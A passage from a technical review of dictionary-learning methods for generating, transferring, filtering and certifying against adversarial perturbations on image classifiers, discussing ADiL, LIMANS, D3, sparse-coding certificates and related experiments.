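The baselines also look weak. DeepFool by definition returns a perturbation that changes the label, so a fooling rate of 17% means that it failed on most ImageNet images. Ordinary undefended networks are easier to fool than that. On other networks, the image-specific attacks of Gupta and colleagues almost always succeeded on both data sets, and even the small universal perturbations of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues worked on most ImageNet images. The low rates are more likely due to the settings of the competing attacks, such as a tight size limit or too few steps, than to any robustness of ResNet-18.

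These percentages also come from small samples. Every fooling rate in the table corresponds to a whole number of images out of 128, so ADiL fooled the network on 116 CIFAR-10 images and 49 ImageNet images. Sampling error alone is about ±5 percentage points for CIFAR-10 and ±8 for ImageNet.

I think the CIFAR-10 result is evidence that a modest number of directions, combined separately for each image, can fool a standard network on most images it was not trained on, with much smaller perturbations than a single vector requires. It is not evidence that ADiL is a better attack than PGD or DeepFool. The first conclusion is doubtful on ImageNet, where ADiL failed on more than 60% of the images.

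### Reusing directions on other networks

The 2021 slides end with two open questions: whether the dictionary is interpretable and whether it is transferable. A 2022 abstract, also titled *Adversarial Dictionary Learning*, describes the atoms as universal attacks and reports that perturbations built from them transfer very well to different architectures.

Patracone, Anquetil and colleagues (2024), in *Linear Modeling of the Adversarial Noise Space*, made transfer between networks a main aim. They start from a trade-off between attacks tailored to one image, which work well on the network they were made for but tend to fail on others, and universal perturbations, which succeed less often. In their model, LIMANS, each perturbation is again a linear combination of universal directions, and they give two stochastic-gradient algorithms for learning the directions. In tests on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet,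 they found that the resulting attacks were very likely to succeed, were robust, and transferred significantly better than attacks not restricted to such combinations usually do.

Restricting an attack to directions that work on thousands of images might help it transfer to other networks. An attack that can change every pixel freely will exploit whatever the source network is most sensitive to on a given image, including quirks that no other network shares. Directions that work on thousands of images are less likely to depend on such quirks. However, directions learned on one network can still exploit a flaw that is specific to that network but present on every image.

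Two different experiments can support a claim of this sort. In the first, the attacker learns the dictionary and computes the code on network A, then adds the resulting perturbation to an image given to network B. This is transfer in the usual sense. In the second, the attacker takes only the dictionary from A and computes a new code with B's gradients. This test is much easier because the attacker can choose the coefficients according to how B responds. Dohmatob and colleagues' analysis implies that even random directions pass it if there are enough of them or if the perturbation is allowed to be long enough. Success in the second experiment is therefore meaningful only when compared with the result for a random dictionary of the same size at the same perturbation length.

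Liu and Canu (2025), in *The data-driven transferable adversarial space*, add a non-linear step by applying a projection to a linear combination of adversarial directions. Their "space" therefore need not be a linear subspace. For example, if the projection clips every entry to at most 1, the vector $(3, 1)$ becomes $(1, 1)$, which is not a multiple of $(3, 1)$, so the perturbations that a single direction can produce form a bent line. They train the directions with a greedy algorithm, which makes the best available choice at each stage instead of optimising everything together.

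They report three main findings from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Adversarial perturbations occupy a space embedded in the space of all images, the space learned on one network is "model-agnostic", and the space learned on a standard network is a subset of the one learned on a robust network. They conclude from the last two findings that the data distribution is the underlying cause of adversarial examples.

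Frecon and colleagues remark that the patterns in the atoms depend on the architecture. This is compatible with the claim that a space is model-agnostic, because two dictionaries can contain different-looking atoms and still both work on a third network. Their atoms may be different mixtures of the same directions, or each dictionary may cover a different part of a larger set of directions that all networks are sensitive to.

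The subset claim fits some of the earlier evidence about robust networks. Gupta and colleagues concluded from slowly falling singular values that an adversarially trained network's perturbations have no shared direction. Liu and Canu's result suggests another reading, in which the robust network's perturbations fill a larger space that includes the standard network's. But the two studies used different data, and a larger space is also more likely to include any given direction by chance. In the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10, a random 300-dimensional subspace contains about 10% of an arbitrary vector's squared length, whereas a strict subset would require 100%.

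The weakest part of the argument is the inference from these findings that the data distribution is the cause. Charles and colleagues' result on the directions that linear classifiers share gives this inference some theoretical support. But networks trained on the same images usually share more than their training data. Tsuzuku and Sato traced part of the sharing between convolutional networks to convolution itself, and Zhang and colleagues found shared directions in networks with random weights, which have learned nothing from the data. Separating these causes requires testing networks of the same design trained on different data, as well as networks of different designs trained on the same data.

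*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) raises a more general objection. According to a well-known theory, networks learn "non-robust features", patterns in the data that help predict the label but that an attacker can easily change. The paper notes that this theory does not directly address adversarial examples that neither add nor remove such features. It also notes that several earlier studies questioned whether features of the data explain all of a network's vulnerability. If there are several kinds of adversarial example, a single space learned from the data may describe one kind well and miss another.

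### Generating universal perturbations with a network

A generator is a non-linear alternative to a dictionary. Mopuri, Ojha and colleagues (2017), in *NAG*, trained a network to turn 10 random numbers into a perturbation with as many entries as the image. As with ADiL, there were no ready-made perturbations to imitate, and the training signal came from the classifier under attack, whose weights stayed fixed. The loss was

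$$-\log(1 - q_c) + \lambda L_d,$$

where $q_c$ is the probability that the classifier still gives to its original answer after the perturbation. The term $L_d$ rewards diversity by pushing apart the classifier's outputs for the same image with two different perturbations. The generator's last layer limits every pixel change to 10.

The table gives the generator's average fooling rates for the same three networks as the earlier table of universal perturbations. Each row is the network the generator was trained against, and each column is the network under attack.

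| Trained against | VGG-19 | GoogLeNet | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 83.8% | 74.5% | 65.4% |
| GoogLeNet | 59.1% | 90.4% | 59.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 53.2% | 62.3% | 87.2% |

All nine rates are 3 to 21 points higher than those of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues. The comparison is fair here because both attacks had the same limit on pixel changes, the same number of training images and 50,000 test images. The largest gains are in transfer. Training one generator against four networks at once improved transfer further. Its perturbations fooled three other networks on 76.4% of images on average, compared with 71.3% for the best generator trained against one of the four.

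The generator and ADiL use their low-dimensional codes differently. Mopuri and colleagues draw the generator's 10-number code at random, and every draw should fool the classifier on most images. ADiL computes a code for each image, and that code need not work on other images. This difference affects whether interpolating between two good codes gives another good one. When Mopuri's team moved in a straight line from one random code to another, the perturbation changed smoothly and the fooling rate stayed high. In a linear dictionary, however, the midpoint between a code and its negative is zero, which produces no perturbation.

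A generator needs more training data than Frecon and colleagues used. Against ResNet-152, its fooling rate rose from 61.5% with 1,000 training images to 87.2% with 10,000 and 91.2% with 50,000. ADiL's eight atoms for CIFAR-10 contain 24,576 numbers, or 192 for each of the 128 training images, so more images might well have improved its dictionary too.

A generator also has no list of directions to inspect. The effect of changing one of its 10 inputs on the perturbation can depend on the other nine, whereas a dictionary atom always contributes the same pattern. This is the main argument for a dictionary, provided a linear model can describe the perturbations well enough.

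Liu and colleagues have some evidence that it cannot. Besides the autoencoder described earlier, they tried PCA on gradients from the same 9,000 images and reference network. An attack restricted to the PCA directions performed about as well as the unrestricted attack and much worse than the autoencoder. They attribute the difference to non-linear structure in the gradients. But they kept 9,024 principal components, roughly one per image, so the experiment barely tested a small set of shared directions. PCA also fits the gradients themselves, whereas ADiL chooses its atoms by whether they fool the classifier. Comparing an ADiL dictionary with an autoencoder that has the same number of coefficients would be more informative.

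### Checks the ADiL experiments leave open

Frecon and colleagues' 2021 experiments do not test whether training with a different random seed gives the same atoms. Some SAEs learned different atoms from different seeds, even though they had billions of activations to fit. ADiL's atoms are less constrained than an SAE's, because they don't have to reconstruct anything. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) looked for perpendicular directions that each fool a network on the same input, and found spaces of about 25 dimensions, partly shared between two models. If the loss is roughly linear near the image and the attacker may use perturbations $c$ times as long as the smallest one that fools the network, a direction works if the gradient's component along it is at least $1/c$ of the gradient's length. By Pythagoras's theorem, at most $c^2$ perpendicular directions meet this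 condition, which allows 25 directions at five times the smallest length and 100 at ten times. Since ADiL's perturbations are much larger than the smallest ones, different starting atoms could easily lead to different dictionaries that fool the network equally often.

A test of whether different seeds produce the same dictionary should compare the dictionaries' spans and the spatial frequencies of their atoms, as well as the atoms themselves. Similar fooling rates are not sufficient evidence. Mopuri and colleagues trained their generator 10 times against the same network and got fooling rates between 93.3% and 93.7%, but the perturbations could still have differed. Comparing only individual atoms could miss similarities between dictionaries. Mopuri and colleagues observed that universal perturbations from separate runs of the older algorithm look very similar, while Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues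 found theirs nearly perpendicular. These findings can both be right, because a striped pattern shifted by a quarter of its wavelength looks almost the same but is perpendicular to the original. Convolutional networks apply the same filters everywhere, so they may respond to both patterns in much the same way.

The second gap is the lack of simpler dictionaries as controls. In 3,072 dimensions, the gradient's projection onto the span of eight random directions has about 5% of the gradient's length, so perturbations made from those directions would need to be about 20 times as long as the smallest adversarial perturbation. With 100 random directions, the factor is between five and six. Plotting the fooling rate against the perturbation size for learned atoms, random atoms, singular vectors of stacked perturbations, and the waves of Tsuzuku and Sato would show how much the learning contributes.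 The same plot should include PGD and DeepFool, run for enough steps to succeed.

ADiL's fooling rate shows only that the span of its dictionary contains some perturbation that works on each image. It doesn't show that the atoms describe perturbations from other attacks. To test this, one could run unrestricted DeepFool or PGD on new images and measure what share of each perturbation's squared length lies in the span. In the earlier example of an adversarially trained network, that share could be as low as 4% even though the directions were real.

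Finding out what single atoms mean requires interventions like those used for SAEs. Setting the coefficients of the frog's code to zero one at a time would show whether both atoms are necessary for the answer "deer". Adding the same two atoms to other frogs, and to images of other animals, would show whether their effect is consistent. Training a dictionary with $\lambda_1 = 0$ would show whether sparsity makes the atoms more interpretable or only gives a different set of directions for the same span.

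The tests should also cover more networks. LeNet and ResNet-18 are both convolutional, so the directions they share could come from that design. Generators have already been tested more widely. *Learning Transferable Adversarial Perturbations*, by Nakka and Salzmann, tested generated perturbations when both the architecture and the data differed from those used in training. A similar test for a dictionary would learn the atoms and compute the codes on a convolutional network, then add the resulting perturbations to images given to a vision transformer. The comparison should also include a network with random weights, as it should for activation dictionaries.

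## Removing and identifying perturbations with dictionaries

Defenders have used dictionaries in three ways. A dictionary of clean images can filter out a perturbation before the image reaches the classifier. A second dictionary, made of perturbations, can help identify the kind of attack. Defenders can also train the classifier on perturbations built from the atoms of an adversarial dictionary.

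### Rebuilding images from clean patches

The filtering methods use the same assumption as noise removal, that a few atoms can reproduce a clean patch but not the perturbation added to it. The defender computes a sparse code for each patch of the incoming image, rebuilds the patch from the code, and gives the classifier the rebuilt image.

The three-atom dictionary shows when this works. Suppose the clean patch is $(1.2, 1.6)$, which is twice the third atom, and each code may use one atom. The filter completely removes a perturbation of length 0.5 at right angles to that atom, because matching pursuit still picks the third atom with coefficient 2. It removes none of a perturbation along the atom. A perturbation of length 0.7 in the direction $(-0.8, 0.6)$ turns the patch into $(0.64, 2.02)$, and matching pursuit switches to the second atom. The rebuilt patch is $(0, 2.02)$, which is about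 1.27 from the clean one, nearly twice the length of the perturbation.

*Denoising Dictionary Learning Against Adversarial Perturbations* (Mitro, Bridge and Prestwich, 2018) applied the idea to overlapping 8 × 8 patches, using orthogonal matching pursuit to compute the codes. One of the attacks it tested, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), changes every pixel by the same amount in whichever direction raises the loss. On CIFAR-10, FGSM cut the accuracy of five networks from 60–78% to 16% or less, and rebuilding the images restored it to 56–70%. On MNIST, accuracy after rebuilding was 74–90%, compared with 94–99% on clean images. However, Mitro and colleagues appear to have learned the dictionary from clean versions of the same test images, which a real defender would not have.

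*Divide, Denoise, and Defend against Adversarial Attacks* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Shrivastava and Tuzel, 2018) scaled the approach to ImageNet with a method called D3. Its atoms are real image patches. The algorithm samples them mostly from regions that strongly affect the classifier's output, and accepts a patch only if the atoms chosen so far reproduce it poorly. This keeps the atoms far apart, so a small perturbation is less likely to make matching pursuit switch atoms. Each step of matching pursuit has its own dictionary, and the later dictionaries contain residuals instead of patches. With two atoms per patch, 88% of patches came out the same with and without the perturbation, compared with 80% for a single shared dictionary.

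The argument for D3 is that representing a $P \times P$ patch with $\kappa$ atoms lets an attacker locally affect only $\kappa$ dimensions of the patch instead of $P^2$. Under ideal conditions, the smallest successful perturbation grows by a factor of $P/\sqrt{\kappa}$, which is 8 for a 16 × 16 patch and four atoms. But this holds only while the choice of atoms stays the same. Using more atoms per patch raises accuracy on clean images but also reproduces more of the perturbation. Four atoms worked best against DeepFool.

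### Attackers who know about the defence

DeepFool perturbations with 6% of the image's L2 norm cut the accuracy of an undefended ResNet-50 to 9.2%. With the D3 filter in its most robust setting, accuracy under the same attack was 64.4%, compared with 69.0% on clean images. But the attacker had computed these perturbations for the network alone. When the attacker also took the filter into account, accuracy fell to 13.0%.

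The attacker cannot differentiate through the filter because matching pursuit chooses atoms discretely. The attacker can instead use backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which runs the filter, computes the network's gradient at the filtered image, and uses that gradient as if the filter had left the image unchanged.

A test against an unaware attacker measures only how well a perturbation transfers from the bare network to the network with a filter in front. Perturbations often transfer poorly, so almost any change to the system can look like a defence, even if equally small perturbations would fool the new system. In the D3 results, for example, knowing the network's exact weights hardly helped an attacker who ignored the filter. Accuracy was 64.4% under that attack and 64.8% when the attacker used a separately trained ResNet-50 instead. Mitro's team tested only unaware attackers,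 so their results do not show how robust the filtered networks are.

Adding randomness to D3 raised accuracy against the aware DeepFool attack to 34.3%. For each patch, the randomised filter considers only a random fifth of the atoms, then picks at random between the two that match best. An attacker could average the gradient over many random draws to find a perturbation that works for most of them. The paper reports no such attack, so the true accuracy may be lower.

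### A certificate for sparse codes

A certificate is a proof that no perturbation up to a stated length, whatever attack produces it, can change the classifier's answer on a given input. Sulam, Muthukumar and Arora (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Supervised Sparse Coding*, derived such a certificate for a classifier that computes the L1-penalised code of an input and then applies linear class weights to the code. Training adjusts the dictionary and the class weights together.

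The certificate depends on how close the inactive atoms are to entering the code. Let $r = x - Dz$ be the residual of the best code. Every active atom satisfies $|d_j^\top r| = \lambda$, and every inactive one satisfies $|d_j^\top r| \le \lambda$. The difference $\lambda - |d_j^\top r|$ is therefore zero for an active atom and measures how far an inactive one is from becoming active. The encoder gap $\tau_s$ is the $(s+1)$-th smallest of these differences, so all but $s$ atoms are at least $\tau_s$ away from entering the code. It depends on the atoms' correlations with the residual, not on a gap between large and small coefficients.

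Sulam and colleagues prove that the predicted class cannot change under any perturbation of length at most

$$\min\left\{ \frac{\tau_s}{2},\; \frac{\rho \sqrt{1 - \eta_s}}{c} \right\}.$$

Here $\rho$ is the gap between the highest and second-highest class scores, and $c$ is the largest distance between the weight vectors of two classes. $\eta_s$ is zero if the atoms in every set of $s$ are mutually perpendicular, and it approaches 1 as some set approaches linear dependence. The first limit keeps the distant atoms out of the code. Under this limit, a perturbation of length $\nu$ moves the code by at most $\nu/\sqrt{1-\eta_s}$, and the second limit ensures that this movement cannot change the predicted class. Computing $\eta_s$ exactly is generally intractable, so in practice a bound based on the inner products between atoms replaces it.

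For the input $(0.6, 0.8)$, the three-atom dictionary and $\lambda = 0.1$, the code uses only the third atom, with coefficient 0.9, and the residual is $(0.06, 0.08)$. The three differences are 0.04, 0.02 and 0. With $s = 1$, the encoder gap is 0.02 and the first limit is 0.01. The second atom enters the code only when a perturbation reaches a length of about 0.033, so the guarantee is conservative. Raising $\lambda$ to 0.3 triples the gap but shrinks the coefficient to 0.7.

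The gap cannot exceed $\lambda$, so no input can have a certified radius above $\lambda/2$. A larger $\lambda$ raises this ceiling but gives the classifier simpler codes, which can reduce accuracy. On MNIST, Sulam's team trained classifiers with 256 atoms and $\lambda$ set to 0.2 and 0.3. The theory assumes inputs of length at most 1, so these certificates can cover perturbations of at most 0.10 and 0.15.

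The classifier correctly labelled and certified a similar share of 200 test images to randomised smoothing. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image, takes a vote, and gives a guarantee that holds with high probability. The sparse coding certificate is deterministic and takes little computation once the code is known. It also assumes less than the earlier guarantees of Romano's team, which required the data to follow a sparse model. A defender can measure the encoder gap on each image.

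The method is harder to extend to large images, because the shifted filters in a convolutional dictionary can overlap heavily, which makes the certified radius tiny. A second theorem bounds the difference between the loss under attack on new data and on the training data, but the bound is too loose to be useful for a dataset the size of MNIST. Its leading term is the maximum loss times $\sqrt{(d+1)p/n}$, for $d$ pixels, $p$ atoms and $n$ training images. With MNIST's 784 pixels and 60,000 training images and a dictionary of 256 atoms, this term is 1.8 times the maximum loss, before the logarithmic factors.

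### Dictionary layers inside the network

*Boosting Adversarial Robustness and Generalization with Dictionary Structure* (Hou, Gao and colleagues, 2025) replaced each convolutional layer of a ResNet with a few iterations of a sparse coding solver, so that the layer's output is a sparse code of its input. The first version used the usual objective with squared reconstruction error. On CIFAR-10, tuning its sparsity penalty raised accuracy under the heaviest random noise from 23.8% to 33.4%. Sparse codes alone gave almost no protection against PGD, an attack that uses the network's gradients. Even with the tuned penalty, accuracy was 0.13% when PGD could change each pixel by up to 8/255 of the full range.

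Hou and colleagues blame the squared error, which lets a few large deviations dominate the code. Suppose a flat patch has nine pixels of value 1 and an attacker changes one of them to 10. Fitting a flat atom by squared error moves the estimated brightness from 1 to 2, the new average, whereas fitting it by absolute error leaves the estimate at 1. Their "elastic" layer combines the two:

$$\min_z \; \frac{\beta}{2}\|x - Dz\|_2^2 + \frac{1-\beta}{2}\|x - Dz\|_1 + \lambda \|z\|_1 ,$$

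where each layer learns its own $\beta$ between 0 and 1. The solver is a version of ISTA that recomputes a weight for every entry of the residual at each iteration and gives large errors less weight.

They combined these layers with several existing adversarial training methods. The table gives the accuracy of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, again with changes of up to 8/255.

| Training method | Ordinary layers | Squared-error dictionary layers | Elastic dictionary layers |
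|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 42.14% | 43.70% | 52.90% |
| TRADES-2.0 | 36.40% | 34.90% | 47.20% |
| PORT | 55.14% | 54.00% | 56.30% |
| HAT | 53.16% | 54.30% | 59.07% |

The squared-error layers change accuracy by less than two points in either direction. The elastic layers raise accuracy for every training method by 1 to 11 points, but the gain is smallest for PORT, which had the strongest baseline. With HAT, accuracy on clean images also rises, from 85.95% to 86.84%.

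The main worry with such a result is gradient masking, in which a defence makes the gradients unhelpful to the attacker without making the network harder to fool. Hou's team checked for this in several ways. Replacing the derivative of the soft-thresholding step, as in BPDA, lowered accuracy under attack only from 53.29% to 53.20%. Gradients estimated from small changes to the input agreed with the computed ones to within 0.2%. Perturbations made for other networks did less harm than those made for the elastic network itself.

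These checks are reassuring but incomplete. When PGD could change each pixel by up to 64/255, a quarter of the full range, accuracy was still 12.45%, although a strong attack should almost always succeed with that much freedom. For the HAT version at 32/255, PGD left accuracy at 13.69% and AutoAttack left it at only 2.10%, so the AutoAttack figures are more trustworthy. The BPDA test also leaves the reweighting step unchanged, although the weight of a residual entry can rise to 500 as its error approaches zero. An attack designed around that step would be a harder test.

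The outlier explanation is also less certain than the gain in accuracy. With a limit of 8/255 on every pixel, an attacker cannot create an outlier like the one in the nine-pixel example. Outliers could still arise in later layers, where nothing limits the change to a single activation. The measurements fit this, since the attack changed the elastic network's activations less than those of the squared-error version, especially in deeper layers.

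### Separating the image from the attack

Filtering treats the perturbation as whatever the clean dictionary fails to explain. Thaker, Giampouras and Vidal (2022), in *Reverse Engineering ℓp attacks*, model it explicitly with a second dictionary. They write the attacked image as

$$x' = D_s c_s + D_a c_a ,$$

where $D_s c_s$ is the clean image and $D_a c_a$ the perturbation. Neither dictionary is learned. The columns of $D_s$ are training images, in one block per class. The columns of $D_a$ are perturbations computed for training images, in one block for each combination of class and attack type.

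The three attack types differ in what they limit. An $\ell_1$ attack limits the sum of the absolute pixel changes, an $\ell_2$ attack limits the perturbation's ordinary length, and an $\ell_\infty$ attack limits the largest change to any pixel. With ten classes, $D_s$ has 10 blocks and $D_a$ has 30. If the model holds, an attacked image needs one block from each dictionary, and the positions of those blocks identify the class and the attack type. To find them, Thaker and colleagues solve

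$$\min_{c_s,\, c_a} \; \sum_i \|c_{s,i}\|_2 + \sum_{i,j} \|c_{a,i,j}\|_2 \quad \text{subject to } x' = D_s c_s + D_a c_a ,$$

where $i$ runs over classes and $j$ over attack types. The penalty adds up the lengths of the blocks, so it acts like an L1 norm between blocks and drives whole blocks to zero. Within a block, it does not favour sparse coefficients.

In practice, the algorithm allows some reconstruction error. It starts with every coefficient at zero, adds the class block and the attack block that best match the residual, solves the resulting small problem, and repeats with weaker penalties. It then chooses the class block that leaves the smallest error and, for that class, the attack type that leaves the smallest error.

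The argument for the attack model uses the fact that ReLU networks are linear within regions of the input space. The gradient at a test image should be a combination of the gradients at training images in the same region, provided the region contains enough training images of the right class. This argument applies to one-step $\ell_2$ attacks, which follow the gradient, but not to one-step $\ell_\infty$ attacks, which use only the signs of its entries.

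Recovery succeeds for every image in the model exactly when the lowest objective value achievable with the correct blocks is always smaller than the lowest achievable with wrong blocks. This is guaranteed if the atoms in the correct blocks are spread well enough that every vector in their span is closer to one of them than any competing atom is to the span. For example, if there are two correct blocks, each with a single atom, and the two atoms are perpendicular, a vector in their plane can be up to 45° from the nearer one, so the condition requires every competing atom to be more than 45° from the plane. The clean images and the perturbations must also not share any direction, or the split between them would be ambiguous.

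Perturbations of different types for the same image are unlikely to meet such a condition. If the entries of the image's gradient follow a Gaussian distribution, the cosine between the gradient and its sign vector is about $\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.80$, so the $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ atoms for that image are only about 37° apart.

Thaker's team tested the method on MNIST and on photographs of 38 people's faces under varying light. The face photographs come close to meeting the assumption that each class lies in a low-dimensional subspace. The table gives accuracy averaged over the three attack types. The fourth column shows the original network's accuracy on the recovered clean images.

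| Data set | Network under attack | Clean dictionary only | Both dictionaries | Both, then network | Attack type identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 24.3% | 70.3% | 96.3% | 91.0% | 55.7% |
| MNIST | 28.7% | 68.3% | 82.8% | 82.6% | 51.9% |

Adding the attack dictionary improves classification accuracy by 26 percentage points for faces and 14 for MNIST. It also reconstructs the faces much better. When the network classified faces rebuilt from the clean dictionary alone, its accuracy was 2.3%, about the same as guessing at random among 38 people.

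The method is less successful at identifying the type of attack. It identified $\ell_1$ attacks correctly in only 39% of cases for faces and 37% for MNIST, close to the 33% expected from guessing. Its best results were 76% for $\ell_2$ attacks on faces and 73% for $\ell_\infty$ attacks on MNIST. Stronger attacks were easier to identify but made the digit harder to classify. The attack dictionary contained only PGD perturbations, yet on MNIST the method also identified the type of three other attacks 58–79% of the time, so perturbations from different algorithms have something in common. However, none of these three was an $\ell_1$ attack, the hardest type to identify.

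On MNIST, the method's average accuracy was higher than that of several adversarially trained networks, the best of which reached 73.6%. But as in the early filtering tests, the perturbations were designed to fool the original network, and Thaker's team reports no attack on the block-sparse method itself. An attacker who knew both dictionaries could look for a perturbation that makes the decomposition choose the wrong pair of blocks. The 96.3% is therefore evidence that the decomposition can undo a known kind of attack, which could be useful for investigating an incident afterwards, but it doesn't show that the method would stop an attacker who adapts.

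### Training on perturbations from an adversarial dictionary

Frecon and colleagues used ADiL, their method for learning adversarial directions, to generate extra training images labeled with their correct classes. They propose two ways to do this. The first adds to each training image the perturbation $Dz_i$ that ADiL found for it. The second keeps the dictionary $D$ but draws random coefficients from a Laplace distribution fitted to the learned codes, so it can generate unlimited new perturbations along the same directions.

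The table sets ADiL's earlier fooling rates against an undefended LeNet beside those against a defended one.

| Attacker's atoms | 2 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 25.78% | 56.25% | 60.15% | 46.09% | 57.81% |
| With defence | 15.62% | 30.46% | 53.90% | 44.53% | 56.25% |

The defence nearly halves the success rate of an attack that uses five atoms but barely affects attacks that use 15 or 20. If the test again used 128 images, the defence stopped the five-atom attack on 33 of them but the 20-atom attack on only two, and a difference of two images could easily be due to chance.

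The pattern suggests that LeNet became resistant to a few particular directions, and that a larger dictionary let the attacker use others. Attacks with five and 20 atoms fooled the undefended network about equally often, so a difference in attack strength cannot explain the pattern. However, Frecon's team does not state how many atoms the defender's dictionary had, which of the two training methods produced the results, or whether the attacker learned a new dictionary against the defended network. If the attacker kept the old dictionary, learning a new one might overcome even the protection against five atoms.

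A calculation shows why blocking a few directions helps so little. Suppose training made a network completely insensitive to directions that contained half of the gradient's squared length, without changing the rest of the gradient. The gradient would then be 71% as long as before, so in the linear approximation the smallest successful perturbation would be only 41% longer.

Other narrow adversarial training has failed in a similar way. In Thaker et al.'s MNIST comparison, a network trained on $\ell_2$ attacks classified 69.2% of images correctly under an $\ell_2$ attack but only 0.4% under an $\ell_\infty$ attack. The D3 paper cites results for an ImageNet network trained on FGSM perturbations, which kept 69.2% accuracy against FGSM but 1.8% against DeepFool. Training with a fixed dictionary is narrower still. One remedy would be to relearn the dictionary as the network changes, much as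 standard adversarial training computes new perturbations against the current weights at every step.

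## Relating adversarial directions to the network's own features

An adversarial atom is a pattern of pixel changes, while a feature atom is a direction in a layer's activations, so comparing them requires converting the pixel changes into a change in activations. Adding a small adversarial atom $d$ to the input shifts the activation by about $Jd$, where $J$ is the Jacobian of that layer with respect to the pixels. Encoding this shift with an activation dictionary would show which feature atoms it involves. Frecon and colleagues did not do this for ADiL's atoms, so the evidence comes from other kinds of perturbation.

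Researchers have offered three explanations of why perturbations work, and each implies something different about that shift. If perturbations exploit patterns that really predict the label, the shift should consist largely of atoms related to the target class. If they exploit interference between features in superposition, it should be spread over many atoms that have little to do with either class. If the weakness lies in the dictionary of the images themselves, perturbations should disturb an image's sparse code whichever network the attacker targeted. More than one of these explanations could be true of the same network.

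### Patterns that predict the label

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues proposed in 2019 that classifiers rely on non-robust features, which are predictive but easily changed patterns. Park, Wei and colleagues (2021) describe and repeat the main experiment from that work in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*. The researcher picks a random target class for each training image, perturbs the image towards that class, and relabels it with the target. A photograph of a dog might now have the label "truck". The visible content no longer has any relation to the labels, so a new network trained on these images can learn the classes only from the perturbations.

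Park and colleagues used ten broad classes built from ImageNet, such as dogs, birds and trucks. The new network classified 74.5% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.7% for a network trained on the original data. The perturbations must therefore contain much information about the target class that also applies to real photographs. A small part of this information could come from robust features, since a perturbation can slightly strengthen those too.

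They then required several images to share one perturbation. The table shows how well the new network did as the number of images grew.

| Images sharing a perturbation | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary images | 74.5% | 57.1% | 61.3% | 57.4% | 34.3% | 21.8% | 19.1% |

With universal perturbations and the best training settings, accuracy was 23.2%. It rose only to 23.9% when the images sharing a perturbation came from a single class, and to 27.1% when they came from a single subclass, such as one breed of dog. The drop in accuracy therefore comes mostly from sharing a perturbation across images and much less from the variety of those images. Sharing also leaves fewer distinct patterns in the training set, and a network could memorise them, so the drop may overstate how much signal universal perturbations lack.

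ADiL's atoms fall somewhere in this range, because many images share them but each image combines them differently. Running the relabelling test on perturbations from an adversarial dictionary would show how much predictive signal those perturbations keep.

### What universal perturbations look like

Universal perturbations are easier to recognise than perturbations made for one image, even though they carry less signal. When enlarged, they show patches that look like bird heads, car outlines or mushrooms. Park and colleagues cut 64 random patches of 80 × 80 pixels from a perturbation and tested each alone. The patches that most often produced the target class were also those in which a person could most easily see that class. Perturbations made for one image showed no such patches. They also stopped working when shifted by more than eight pixels, while universal perturbations kept some of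 their effect.

Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, reached a similar conclusion using a different method. They gave the classifier VGG-19 an image, a perturbation, and their sum as separate inputs, and correlated the resulting vectors of 1,000 class scores. A high correlation between the scores for the perturbation and those for the sum means that the perturbation largely determines the output.

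They first checked the measure on 1,000 pairs of ordinary photographs. In 445 pairs, VGG-19 gave the sum of the two photographs the same class as one of them, and that photograph had the higher correlation 96% of the time. They then added a universal perturbation aimed at the class "sea lion" to a photograph. The sum's scores followed the perturbation's and were almost unrelated to the photograph's. A universal perturbation with no target class also dominated, but less strongly.

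A perturbation computed by PGD for one image behaved differently. By itself, it produced scores only weakly related to those for the image and perturbation combined. The combined input largely kept the image's own scores, yet the predicted class changed. Zhang, Benz and colleagues conclude that universal perturbations are features by themselves, with the image acting as noise, while per-image perturbations form features only in combination with their image. The main analysis uses one image and one target class, with further cases in a supplement.

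This result is compatible with the 74.5% accuracy from per-image perturbations. Different images activate different units in a ReLU network, so a perturbation fitted to the Jacobian at one photograph may do little on a blank background. A network can also learn from a weak class component if thousands of examples share it. Similarly, in an earlier example, a class direction with only 4% of each perturbation's squared length was enough to separate the classes.

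The evidence on transfer is harder to reconcile. Park and colleagues found that universal perturbations transferred less well than per-image ones to a second ResNet-18 and to a VGG-16. Patracone's team reported the opposite for LIMANS, which combines learned universal directions. The two teams measured transfer differently. Park's team considered only images that had fooled the first network, and counted a success only if the second network chose the target class. LIMANS also chooses a new combination of directions for each image, whereas a universal perturbation is the same for every image. I would not treat either result as a general rule about shared directions.

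### Interference between overlapping features

Suppose a two-dimensional layer represents one feature along $(1, 0)$ and a second along $(0.6, 0.8)$, so that their inner product is 0.6. When only the second is present, at strength 1, interference makes the reading for the first 0.6 instead of 0. A threshold of 0.7 suppresses this false reading. But an attacker who raises the second feature to 1.2 lifts the reading to 0.72, and the first feature registers as present even though it is absent from the input. If the directions were perpendicular, the strength of the second feature would not affect the reading for the first.

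Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, built a classification task around this idea. The input lists the evidence for each class, and the correct answer is the class with the most evidence. A linear network must compress the evidence into a layer with fewer dimensions than classes before scoring the classes. If $W_e$ is the compression matrix and $w_j$ and $w_k$ are the directions that score classes $j$ and $k$, the most efficient perturbation from $j$ to $k$ is

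$$\delta \propto W_e^\top (w_k - w_j).$$

This is the earlier formula for a linear classifier, with the compression step written out. The true class can be recomputed after any perturbation, so the task also makes it possible to tell adversarial examples from inputs whose correct answer has changed.

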